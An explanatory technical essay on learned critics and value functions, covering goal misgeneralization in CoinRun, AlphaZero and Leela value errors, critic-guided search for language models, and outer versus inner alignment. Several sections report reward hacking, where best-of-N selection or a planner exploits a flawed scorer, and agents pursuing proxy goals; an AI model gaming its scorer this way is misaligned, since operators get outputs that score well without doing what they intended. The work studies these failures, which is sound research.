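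The formal definition of goal misgeneralization tries to distinguish agents that pursue a wrong goal from systems that pursue none. Let $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ be the probability of the recorded behaviour $\tau$ if the system is seeking some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. Let $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ be its probability if the system is a "device" that follows a fixed rule with no goal, averaged over many possible rules. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. Langosco and colleagues computed both in a small grid world. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that kept walking to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that moved randomly from unfamiliar starting points. The calculation quickly requires too much computation in larger environments, so in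 their other experiments they judged the behaviour directly.

### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they tested it on levels with the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the hazards but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

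Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated this part of the experiment in *CoinRun*. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of 50,000 test levels, while a scripted player that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. They think the trained agent's small lead may come from its skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. They were promoting their company's remedy, but this result agrees with the original.

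Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. At the end of a level with no coin in view, an agent that keeps pushing right will earn nothing, so the true $V^\pi$ is close to 0 and the critic's high value is a large error. Images from the middle of a level are harder to interpret, because if the agent ignores coins, a visible coin raises $V^\pi$ only by the chance that the agent runs into it.

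They also calculated which pixels most affected the critic's output. The end wall affected it at least as much as the coin did, though they caution that the coin may still have had some influence.

Up to this point, the actor and the critic could have learned the same wrong goal. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall and was lower once it had passed through. The agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall, whereas an actor pursuing what the critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned "get to the wall" and the actor "move right", and that neither had learned "get the coin".

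The actor's and critic's outputs disagreed even though the two shared most of their layers. But the test put both in situations they had not been trained on. Training episodes ended at the coin, so training never required the actor to stop or turn back, or the critic to estimate the value of the space behind a wall. "Move right" may be more of a habit than a goal. Either way, the critic wrongly predicts the agent's behaviour.

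### Why a perfect critic would not guarantee the actor's goal

Suppose two critics agree on every state the agent visits in training, but one is right everywhere and the other predicts reward from the wall instead of the coin. This is possible in CoinRun because the coin is always next to the wall in the training levels. The critics would give different estimates for a coin in the middle of a level, but PPO uses the critic's estimates only at visited states. So if the actor is a separate network, both critics lead to the same advantages, the same updates and, with the same random seed, the same actor.

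If the actor and critic share layers, a perfect critic might help indirectly, because it would need features that detect coins, which the actor could also use. But the actor's own updates wouldn't favour "get the coin" over "move right", because in training both goals lead to the same actions. Langosco and colleagues also point out that differences between actor and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function.

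More varied experience helps. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent became much better at pursuing the coin in the test levels. But a small share may not always be enough. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training approximately maximizes the *average* return. An agent that ignores the coin in 2% of levels loses at most 2% of the available reward, and a loss that small can easily remain after approximate training. The paper shows that the problem can't occur if training approximately minimizes the worst-case *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own, because even a single level in which the agent runs past the coin then counts as a serious failure. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though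 they didn't always find a policy that minimizes worst-case regret.

### When AlphaZero's outputs disagree

AlphaZero's policy and value outputs also share a network, and nothing in its training requires them to agree. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss for one position is

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log p(a)$$

where $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the value estimate, $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the search gives move $a$, and $p(a)$ is the probability from the policy output. The squared term trains $v$, the logarithmic term trains $p$, and no term compares them.

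Many of the value errors that Grupen and colleagues found in their optimal tic-tac-toe player were confident. Values run from −1 to +1, so the squared error can't exceed 4, and a cluster of errors was above 3.5. An error that large means the estimate was below −0.87 in a won position or above 0.87 in a lost one. In some positions, the policy output chose the winning move while the value output predicted a loss.

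To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues turn the value estimates into a second policy, $\pi_v$, which looks one move ahead. If $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, then

$$\pi_v(a) = \frac{e^{v(s_a)}}{\sum_b e^{v(s_b)}}, \qquad D = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_v(a)}$$

The divergence $D$ is 0 if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart.

However, $D$ can be large when nothing is wrong. All nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw with best play, so a perfect value network would make $\pi_v$ choose among them evenly. A program that always opens in the centre would then have a $D$ of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, although its choice is optimal and its values are correct. This may help explain why, when Grupen and colleagues started training games from random positions, the value estimates became almost perfect but the average divergence was higher than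 for ordinary AlphaZero.

They modified the training in two ways. For some moves, chosen at random, the program plays from $\pi_v$ instead of from the search, so its training also covers positions that its own value estimates lead to. For each stored position, the program generates rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped versions, and adds the one whose value estimate differs most from the estimate for the original. In tic-tac-toe, this cut the average squared error on rarely visited and unseen positions from 1.44 to 0.64. The share of all positions with an error above 3 fell from about 4% to 0.6%.

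Larger games have too many positions to check every one, so Grupen and colleagues looked for ones with large errors. They had AlphaZero play 100,000 games in which it always chose the move its search rated *lowest*, and collected endgame positions where AlphaZero's squared error was above 1.

| Game | Positions | Average squared error: AlphaZero | Average squared error: modified | Divergence: AlphaZero | Divergence: modified |
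|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 tic-tac-toe | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 0.33 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 | 0.98 | 0.43 |

The table includes only positions that AlphaZero misjudged, which is partly why its average errors are high. These averages therefore don't describe its typical accuracy, and almost any newly trained network would look somewhat better on these positions. In 4×4 tic-tac-toe, at least, three separately trained AlphaZero networks had all made large errors on them, so bad luck in one training run can't explain much of the improvement there.

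### How search hides the disagreement

Grupen and colleagues argue that search hides these faults. In tic-tac-toe, AlphaZero ran 25 simulations per move, which is often enough to reach finished games, where the rules determine the score. AlphaZero can then find the right move even if its value network misjudges the current position.

Good play also keeps the program away from most of the positions its value network misjudges, so its match results look perfect. Grupen and colleagues suspect that such hidden faults are partly why superhuman Go programs lose to weak adversaries.

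Strong results can hide faults in the moves as well. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, checked AlphaZero's Connect Four moves against a perfect solver. In 60 games of self-play, 78.5% of its moves were among the solver's best, and no game was free of mistakes. The figure was 59% in randomly generated positions, but they tested only 56. The solver ranks faster wins higher, so some of these mistakes may only have delayed a win. Others were real, because the position repeatedly changes between won, drawn and lost in the game they show in detail. Grupen and colleagues describe their Connect Four program as converging to an optimal strategy, but the evidence for optimal play is much stronger in tic-tac-toe, where they tested the program in 1,000 games against a perfect opponent.

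### A chess network that misses moves its value output rates highly

The largest recent study of this kind of disagreement examines Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program trained in the same way as AlphaZero. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the network's top-ranked move after each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 chess puzzles in which an intermediate layer ranked the right move first but the final policy output ranked another move first. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value output was higher for the position after the right move than for the position after the move the policy ranked first.

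In one puzzle, the winning move is a rook sacrifice. The policy output gives it a probability of 32% and gives a quiet king move 53%. The value output estimates the chance of winning at 99.5% after the sacrifice and 0.9% after the king move, so a program that compared these two values would choose the sacrifice.

This doesn't mean that the two outputs contradict each other about the *same* position. Before the move, the value output gives an average winning chance of only 21.6%, and after the right move 75.6%. Sandmann and colleagues explain the low starting figure with the relation

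$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,V^\pi(s_a)$$

which says that the value of a position is the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how likely the policy is to choose each one. The policy output gives the right move an average probability of just 17%. Weighting the value output's estimates in this way gives a winning chance of 23.0%, close to the 21.6% that it reports directly. The value output is therefore roughly right about $V^\pi$, the prospects of a player who usually misses the winning move. It is far too low as an estimate of $V^*$.

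Sandmann and colleagues trace the wrong choices to a preference for safe play in the network's late layers. When they adjusted the activity of one late layer to weaken this preference, the policy output gave the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. The training objective doesn't seem to be the cause, because when they ran the search that produces Leela's training targets, it spent an average of 93.1% of its visits on the right move. But such positions probably never came up in training.

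They selected these puzzles because the policy output gets them wrong, so 97.0% isn't the rate of disagreement in ordinary play. But they found puzzles of this kind for several Leela networks.

### What a critic reveals about a deployed actor

Inspecting a critic can give a useful warning. In CoinRun, the critic's value estimates didn't depend on the coin, which was a sign that training had not separated the coin from its surroundings, and the actor also ignored the coin. But the critic's estimates didn't predict what the agent would do at the permeable wall. Even if the critic had valued the coin correctly, the actor might still have run past it. This possible mismatch matters for proposals to change a system's values by editing its critic.

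Even an accurate critic doesn't show which states the agent treats as ends and which as means. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes where opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so an accurate critic would have given a high value to picking one up, although keys earned no reward. That value would have been correct whether the agent had learned to want chests or keys. In new mazes with more keys than chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it couldn't use.

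Testing the actor's choices directly is more informative. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 PPO agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes. They then placed each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, running 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, they gave each object one score per agent. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach first more often. The agents' choices were therefore fairly consistent in situations not covered in training.

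Agents trained on one object and then on another often still preferred the first object's features after the second stage. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more in a maze agent. After training to reach a yellow line, the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The proxy an agent learns evidently depends on details of the training set-up, so results from one agent may not carry over to another.

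The same caution applies to the permeable-wall result. The 114 cases are episodes, not separately trained agents, and they come from one game and one network design with shared layers. The critic test does not seem to have been repeated in published work. Brown and Young's agents would suit a repeat well, because it could compare each agent's critic with that agent's measured preferences.

### What a value network reveals about a planner

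If engineers kept the CoinRun critic and had a one-step planner choose the moves, the agent would probably stop at the permeable wall, where the critic's value estimate is highest. The critic's error would then be part of the deployed system's goal. The agent would still miss the coin, as the actor does, but it would end up in a different place.

*Search-contempt* (2025) describes a chess program that looks for positions its network misjudges so that training can correct them. In one training game, the network scored a position at 0.004, or about level, when its true value was around −0.82. The program played the move that led to this position after very little search. One move later, the network's estimate fell to about −0.34.

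A value network can also stop a planner from pursuing a wrong goal. Some planners propose a target state and then estimate whether it is worth pursuing. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a good estimator can reject targets that reflect a misgeneralized goal.

The value network only partly determines the choice. The policy output guides the search, and even small changes in it can matter. In *When Search Teaches Style* (2025), guided training for the board game Gomoku raised the policy output's probability for tactical moves only from 2.5% to 3.4%, but after a search of 32 simulations, the program responded to threats nearly twice as often.

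Kong and colleagues changed the policy output more directly. During training, they added the solver's best moves as an extra target for it, without changing the search or the value targets. They tested this in Connect Four and in Chomp, a game in which players remove parts of a grid and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses. The share of moves that matched the solver's rose from 47% to 100% on a 10×11 Chomp board and from 78.5% to 84.9% in Connect Four. A better policy output also leads to different training games, so some of the gain may have come through better value estimates.

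Whether Leela solves a puzzle also depends on how much it searches. With a single simulation, it plays its policy output's first choice and fails the puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues collected. With enough search, it finds the right moves because the value output rates the resulting positions highly. The final layer favors safe play, so Leela needs more search to find these moves than it would with the policy read from the previous layer, but the final layer helps on puzzles that the policy output already solves.

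## What changes when a language model's critic is kept for use at deployment?

Engineers usually delete the critic after training a language model with PPO. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, kept it and used it to guide a tree search while the model was writing. Their method, PPO-MCTS, is the closest case to a controlled comparison of the critic's roles in training and deployment, because it uses the same network with the same weights in both. The search produced text that scored much higher on the training reward, but it also relied on the critic's estimates for text that the model rarely writes, and those estimates are based on little training data.

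### How PPO-MCTS chooses a token

Before writing each token, PPO-MCTS runs $S$ simulations of an AlphaZero-style search on a tree whose nodes are partial texts and whose branches are possible next tokens. When a simulation reaches an unexplored partial text, it adds only the $k$ next tokens most likely under the policy, and the critic estimates the text's value. If the text is complete, the search uses the real reward instead, if the reward model is available. After the last simulation, PPO-MCTS samples the next token with probabilities that depend on how often the search visited each candidate.

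PPO for language models normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If $p_\theta$ is a token's probability under the trained policy and $p_0$ its probability under the original model, each token earns

$$r = -\beta \log \frac{p_\theta}{p_0}$$

and the last one also earns the task reward. PPO-MCTS includes this term in its search, with $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \bar V(s')$, where $\bar V(s')$ is the average value found below the new text.

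AlphaZero gives untried moves a starting value of 0. A language model's critic can give values in the tens, so if untried tokens started at 0, the first token the search tried could score far above the others and get almost every later visit. Liu and colleagues instead start each untried token at the critic's value for the text before it. Without this change, their best success rate on the main task was 7 points lower.

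### What the search gained

In the main test, PPO had trained GPT-2 large to continue negative prompts with positive text, or the reverse. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Continuations had at most 20 tokens, and the search ran 50 simulations for each. The table gives the results for positive text. (Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, so lower is more fluent.)

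| Method | Text with the wanted sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the PPO policy | 52.4% | 3.57 |
| Best of 50 samples, chosen by the critic | 51.5% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-n, chosen by the reward classifier | 72.2% | 3.58 |
| Critic rescores the likeliest next tokens, no tree | 62.5% | 4.94 |
| Tree search with the reward classifier as its value network | 81.0% | 3.80 |
| Tree search with the critic (PPO-MCTS) | 86.7% | 3.42 |
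| Sampling after five times as much PPO training | 75.5% | 3.87 |
| Sampling after ten times as much PPO training | 86.3% | 4.12 |

For negative text, PPO-MCTS raised the success rate from 65.3% with plain sampling to 91.1%. The networks' weights don't change, so the gain comes entirely from how the program uses them at deployment. Ten times as much training achieved about the same success rate as the search but made the text less fluent. By a naive estimate, the search takes $2S$ times as long as sampling, or 100 times as long here, although reusing parts of the tree reduces this.

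The critic did not help choose among 50 finished texts, probably because PPO trains it only on partial texts, so training does not constrain its output for complete ones. The reward classifier has the opposite weakness, because it learned from complete texts but the search applies it to partial ones.

The other three tasks showed smaller gains.

| Task | Measure | PPO policy | PPO-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
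| Avoiding toxic text | Highest toxicity in 25 samples (lower is better) | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| Writing facts that help another model answer questions | Accuracy of that model | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Helpful and harmless chat | Average reward | 1.72 | 1.75 |

In the chat task, human raters preferred PPO-MCTS by 5 percentage points. The search had to leave out the drift penalty because training had rescaled the rewards by unrecorded factors. Liu and colleagues warn that leaving it out increases the risk of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what the reward should measure.

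The success rate for positive text rose with more search throughout the range they tested, from 64.1% with one simulation per token to 79.0% with ten and 86.7% with fifty. But they treat the reward classifier as the goal on this task, so these figures can't be used to detect a gap between the classifier and what people want. Human raters preferred the sentiment of the PPO-MCTS text, by 49% to 27% for positive text and 47% to 29% for negative. However, the raters found it less relevant to the prompt, by 37% to 44% for positive text and 30% to 50% for negative. The relevance gap for positive text could be chance, but the gap for negative text is less likely to be. The reward covered sentiment and not relevance, so nothing in the search favored relevance except the policy's own probabilities.

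### Text that the critic has rarely scored

Planning with the critic at deployment can lead to worse actions than using the policy alone. Suppose PPO with $\lambda = 1$ has trained the policy in the fork example to pick action A, which leads to the better state, 99.9% of the time. The agent hardly ever picks B and so rarely visits state 2, which means the critic's estimate for that state may still be 3. If it is, a one-step planner that uses the critic will pick B every time.

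PPO-MCTS limits this risk by considering only the policy's $k$ most likely tokens. But it also flattens the policy's probabilities, in effect taking their square roots, so a token that is 900 times less likely than another becomes only 30 times less likely. In a smaller version of the search, this flattening raised the success rate from 67.3% to 84.2%. The critic was evidently still useful on text somewhat different from what the policy usually produces, at least for 20-token continuations.

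The drift penalty gives less protection in search than in training. When the policy samples its own tokens, the penalty is positive on average. But the search can pick a token that PPO taught the policy to avoid. If the token's probability has fallen from 10% to 0.1%, the formula above gives a bonus of $0.15 \times \ln 100$, or about 0.7, at the setting Liu and colleagues used. Some versions of PPO never let the penalty go below zero, which removes the bonus.

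Longer responses may be harder for a critic to guide. *Unlocking the Critic* measures how often its critic ranks a response that turns out correct above one that turns out wrong. Given only the first 256 tokens of each response, the critic ranked responses to different problems correctly about 96% of the time, mostly by distinguishing hard problems from easy ones. But a search has to compare attempts at the same problem, and on those the critic was near chance at 256 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 60% at 1,024 tokens and 84% at 4,096.

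The same critic also failed on unfamiliar text. When the policy could write between 5,120 and 12,288 tokens, about 89% of the responses the critic marked as correct were correct. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, almost no response was complete and the figure fell to 21%. Correct responses were also much rarer under that limit, which by itself lowers the figure. But a policy trained with the critic's scores under this limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1% on held-out problems.

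### Scorers that predict and scorers that judge

Engineers can use learned scorers in other ways to choose a language model's output, but not all of these scorers are value functions. A value function scores an unfinished output by predicting the reward still to come, while a judge rates a finished answer or the steps already written.

In *best-of-N* selection, the model writes $N$ complete responses and the program returns the one with the highest score. In *step-level beam search*, the program scores partial solutions and extends only the best ones. The version in *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), for example, samples four possible next steps for each partial solution, keeps the highest-scoring results and repeats this for up to 20 steps.

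| Arrangement | What the program scores | What the score estimates | Value function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N with a reward model | Finished responses | Quality of the response | No |
| Beam search with a process reward model | Partial solutions | Whether the steps so far are correct | Usually not |
| Beam search with an outcome value model | Partial solutions | Chance of reaching a correct answer | Yes |
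| PPO-MCTS | Partial texts | Expected return | Yes |
| Proof search with a value network | Unfinished proofs | Prospects of completing the proof | Yes |

You can't tell from a scorer's name whether it is a value model or a judge. Math-Shepherd is called a "process reward model", but it learns to score a step from what happens when a model completes the solution from there. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) therefore class it as a value model in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Conversely, the "critic" in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) acts as a judge when it picks the best of eight finished attempts by a coding agent.

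Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter value model on 2.5 million solutions to maths problems. It predicts whether a small reasoning model will reach the right answer from a given token. Their search compares continuations in blocks of 4,096 tokens, keeps the better ones, and then takes a vote among the finished answers, weighted by their values. With 256 responses per problem, this method scored 45.7% on four sets of competition problems. Using the value model only in the final vote scored 43.2%, and an unweighted vote scored 39.7%. So most of the gain came from judging finished answers, and the rest from predicting how unfinished ones would turn out.

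When the value model guides a larger model, it still predicts the *small* model's success. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the search averaged 61.0% across four sets and an ordinary vote averaged 59.6%, but on one set the search scored 59.6% and the vote 67.0%. As in TD-MPC2, part of the reason may be that the value function is for the wrong policy.

### More candidates can mean worse choices

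If a scorer's errors are independent of quality and both are normally distributed, the optimizer's curse makes the winning score too high, but responses with higher scores are still better on average, so adding candidates continues to help. Adding candidates does harm when the responses with the very highest scores are worse than those just below them.

For example, suppose responses are ranked by score from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), and each response's true quality equals its rank, except that the top 5% score highly because of a flaw in the scorer and have a true quality of 0.

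| Candidates | Probability that the winner exploits the flaw | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 96% | 0.04 |

The scorer is right about 95% of responses, yet with 64 candidates the program almost always returns a bad one.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that the average true quality of the chosen response can change direction at most once as the number of candidates, $N$, grows, however true quality varies with the score. The theorem is too strong. Suppose quality is 1 for responses that score below the median, 0 from the median to the 95th percentile, 1 from there to the 99.9th, and 0 above that. With best-of-$N$, the average is then 0.55 with one candidate, 0.24 with four, 0.90 with 100 and 0.01 with 5,000, so it changes direction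 twice. The claim holds for best-of-$N$ if quality rises and then falls only once as the score increases. An engineer who tunes $N$ should therefore try a wide range of values and not stop at the first dip.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured a clear fall in accuracy in practice. They had a 3-billion-parameter model write up to 512 answers to each question and a reward model trained on human preferences pick one, then compared the picks with the known correct answers.

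| Test | Best accuracy at any $N$ | Accuracy at $N = 512$ |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

Even the highest accuracy on the last two tests is low, so models that usually answer such questions correctly may not show the same drops.

The scorer in that experiment judges finished answers. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, also tested true value functions. They compared step-level beam search with independent sampling of solutions, using two 7-billion-parameter models. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one final solution is correct. The table gives the difference in coverage, in percentage points, for one model with an outcome value model.

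| Problems from MATH | Search minus sampling, 1 solution | Search minus sampling, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, when training covered only levels 1 to 4 | +1.2 | −32.8 |

The search lost at 32 solutions even though it generated eight candidates at each step for every solution it kept. In 77% to 89% of failed searches, it had found at least one partial solution that could still lead to the right answer, but it discarded every such solution. Unlike beam search, MCTS can return to partial solutions it has passed over, so the same value errors might harm it less. The loss was also greater on unfamiliar problems, where accurate guidance would be most useful. However, the comparison is of coverage rather than single-answer accuracy, and a user who gets 32 independent solutions still has to find the correct one.

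The scorer's accuracy seems to determine how much search is worthwhile. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a maximum useful width for beam search from the scorer's signal-to-noise ratio. They tested three models on 5,975 questions. Search didn't help at any width when the score was the model's own perplexity, which is very noisy. With a process reward model, the useful width was at the high end of the range. In *From Correctness to Utility* (2026), beam search with several existing scorers also became less accurate as the budget grew.

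A critic can also stop working when engineers upgrade the model it scores. One version of the coding critic, trained only on success and failure, improved the choice among attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did worse than random choice on attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. Versions also trained on detailed rubrics improved the choice for both models.

### Limiting the damage

Many proposed remedies make the program rely less on the single highest score. Khalaf and colleagues recommend *soft* best-of-n, which picks a response with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \cdot \text{score}}$. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. In their simulation of a scorer that misranks the top 5% of responses, a well-chosen $\lambda$ improved true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n with around 50 candidates. But choosing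 $\lambda$ this way requires true scores for a sample of responses.

Yu, Wu and Block penalize unusual responses instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical responses, and subtract its prediction error from the reward model's score. At $N = 512$, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1% on GSM8K and from 1.7% to 11.0% on BIG-Bench Hard. Ignoring the score and picking the most typical response worked better still on BIG-Bench Hard (22.1%) and MATH-500, so including the reward model's score lowered accuracy on those two tests.

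Another option is to filter the candidates before scoring them. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares methods that first discard answers with low confidence or few votes. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores all the candidates together, which improved best-of-64 accuracy by up to 6%. *FUSE* (2026) combines several imperfect scorers without correct answers to calibrate them.

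Running the same scorer repeatedly removes noise from its verdicts but does not correct its bias. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out that repeated verdicts on one answer are not independent. If a scorer accepts a particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of three verdicts accepts it 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 verdicts about 98% of the time. In *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026), language models chose among 128 of their own answers. Even with the best method, accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 percentage points below the share of problems with at least one correct answer. The paper extrapolates that bias accounts for 91% to 99% of the ranking error as computation grows.

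### What an exact checker prevents

An exact checker would close that 14.3-point gap, because it accepts every correct answer and no wrong one. More candidates could then only improve the results. Such checkers exist for formal mathematics. The proof assistant Lean, for example, mechanically checks every step of a proof written in its language.

AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem prover, uses Lean and adds a learned, AlphaZero-style value network to earlier methods of proof search, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In AlphaProof's search, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), each node is the state of an unfinished proof, each branch is a proof step, and the value network estimates how promising a new state is.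 If a step splits the goal into several parts, the program has to prove all of them.

The search can still waste time on a dead end that the value network overrates, or it may never find the proof because the network underrates the right path. But neither error can make Lean accept an invalid proof. Lean's check replaces the estimate with the real outcome before the result is used, as the second step of lookahead does in the fork example.

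The protection covers only what the checker checks. If someone translates a problem into Lean incorrectly, the program may prove the wrong theorem. Software tests are weaker, because a program can pass every test and still contain a bug. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) studies checkers for programming problems, from a contest's public tests to its full set of public and private tests, and the weaker ones accept many wrong programs. Conversation usually has no exact checker, and an agent's action may have consequences before anyone can check it.

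### Which systems use a learned evaluator?

The clearest documented cases are theorem provers, including AlphaProof and *Aristotle* (2025). *Aristotle* searches for Lean proofs with MCTS, using one language model both to propose proof steps and as the value function.

Like DeepSeek-R1, many recent reasoning models have no PPO critic to keep. *Unlocking the Critic* lists Qwen3, Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M1 among them. Their developers could still train a separate scorer and use it at deployment. Best-of-N returns a single response, as ordinary sampling does, so outsiders have no direct way to know whether a learned scorer chose the answer unless the developer documents the selection step.

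## Is a value-function error an outer alignment failure?

If the reward is right, an error in a value function usually doesn't count as an outer alignment failure. It can count as one when a planner keeps using the value estimate, because one can then regard the estimate as the objective the engineers gave the planner. Alignment researchers also use "outer" and "inner" in different ways, so the same error can count as outer, inner or neither.

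### What the definitions compare

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines the *base objective* as the criterion by which training selects among possible systems. In reinforcement learning, this is generally the expected return. The trained system may itself be an optimizer, meaning it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on its own objective. In the paper's terms, such a system is a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective is the *mesa-objective*. Outer alignment concerns whether the base objective matches the designers' intentions, and inner alignment concerns whether the mesa-objective matches the base objective.

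In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger, the paper's first author, tests for outer alignment by asking whether we would like a model that really was trying to optimize the reward it trained on. He gave a stricter version later that year in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, where an objective is outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data", has goals that people would be happy to see it pursue without mistakes.

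This limit excludes ordinary value errors. In reinforcement learning, perfect training means the agent follows the best policy for the environment it experiences. In the fork example, that policy picks action A, even if the critic still overrates state 2 after finite training. If the reward expresses what the designers want, it is outer aligned, and the estimate of 3 shows only that the critic needs more training.

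The limit isn't always easy to apply, though. A commenter on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* points out that a system can get a perfect score on finite data by memorizing the answers, which doesn't seem like trying to do what people want. Similarly, a value network could be right about every state in its training data and arbitrary elsewhere. A participant in the same discussion concedes that the concept of outer alignment starts to break down if the reward function isn't well defined over the whole world.

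Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defines outer and inner alignment for such systems in *The technical alignment problem*. In discussions of his work, outer alignment means that the reward function gives rewards that match what the designers want. Inner alignment means that the learned value function scores plans in line with the rewards they eventually bring.

For a planner, an aligned value function in this sense should match $V^*$ rather than copy the reward function. Accuracy on average isn't enough, because the planner may choose the one disastrous plan that the value function badly overrates.

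Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, describes systems in which an actor proposes plans and a grader evaluates them. In this setting, outer alignment means finding a good enough grader, and inner alignment means training the actor to propose plans that the grader rates highly. Turner criticizes such designs because he expects a capable actor to find plans that the grader mistakenly rates highly. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, he also objects to dividing alignment into outer and inner problems, partly because he thinks human values are inner alignment failures relative to the brain's reward circuitry.

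A contributor to the discussion *Is “outer alignment” meant to be applicable in the general case?* uses the terms more broadly, so that outer alignment covers the training environment as well as the objective, and inner alignment covers the architecture, its biases and the optimization procedure. In this usage, the classification depends on the cause of the error. For example, KataGo was correctly rewarded for winning at Go, but it misjudged loops of stones. This was an outer alignment failure if the training environment caused it, because self-play produced too few loops, and an inner alignment failure if the convolutional architecture caused it.

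### Separating a wrong reward from a wrong estimate

Let $U$ be the return that the designers intend from a given state, $V_R$ the true expected return under the reward they specified, and $\hat V$ the learned estimate. Then

$$U - \hat V = (U - V_R) + (V_R - \hat V)$$

The first term on the right is the *specification gap*. It is zero if the reward measures what the designers want. The second is the *approximation error*, which is the value error with its sign reversed.

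All three quantities have to refer to the same later behaviour. In TD-MPC2, for example, the value estimate is for a different policy from the one the planner follows, so part of the gap between that estimate and the planner's return is neither a specification gap nor an approximation error.

The fork example has no later choices, so this problem doesn't arise. Suppose the designers want state 2 to be worth 0, as before, but may have mistakenly specified a reward of 2 there. State 1 is worth 1 by every measure.

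| Case at state 2 | $U$ | $V_R$ | $\hat V$ | Specification gap | Approximation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fork | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| The two add | 0 | 2 | 3 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| The two cancel | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | +2 | 0 |

A one-step planner picks action B in both of the first two cases, because it compares an estimate of 1 with an estimate of 3. In the original fork, two steps of lookahead reach the real reward of 0, and the planner switches to A. When the reward is wrong as well, the same lookahead reaches a reward of 2, so the planner still picks B. More training doesn't help either, because the estimate falls from 3 towards 2 and never drops below the value of state 1. Lookahead and training can reduce the approximation error but not the specification gap.

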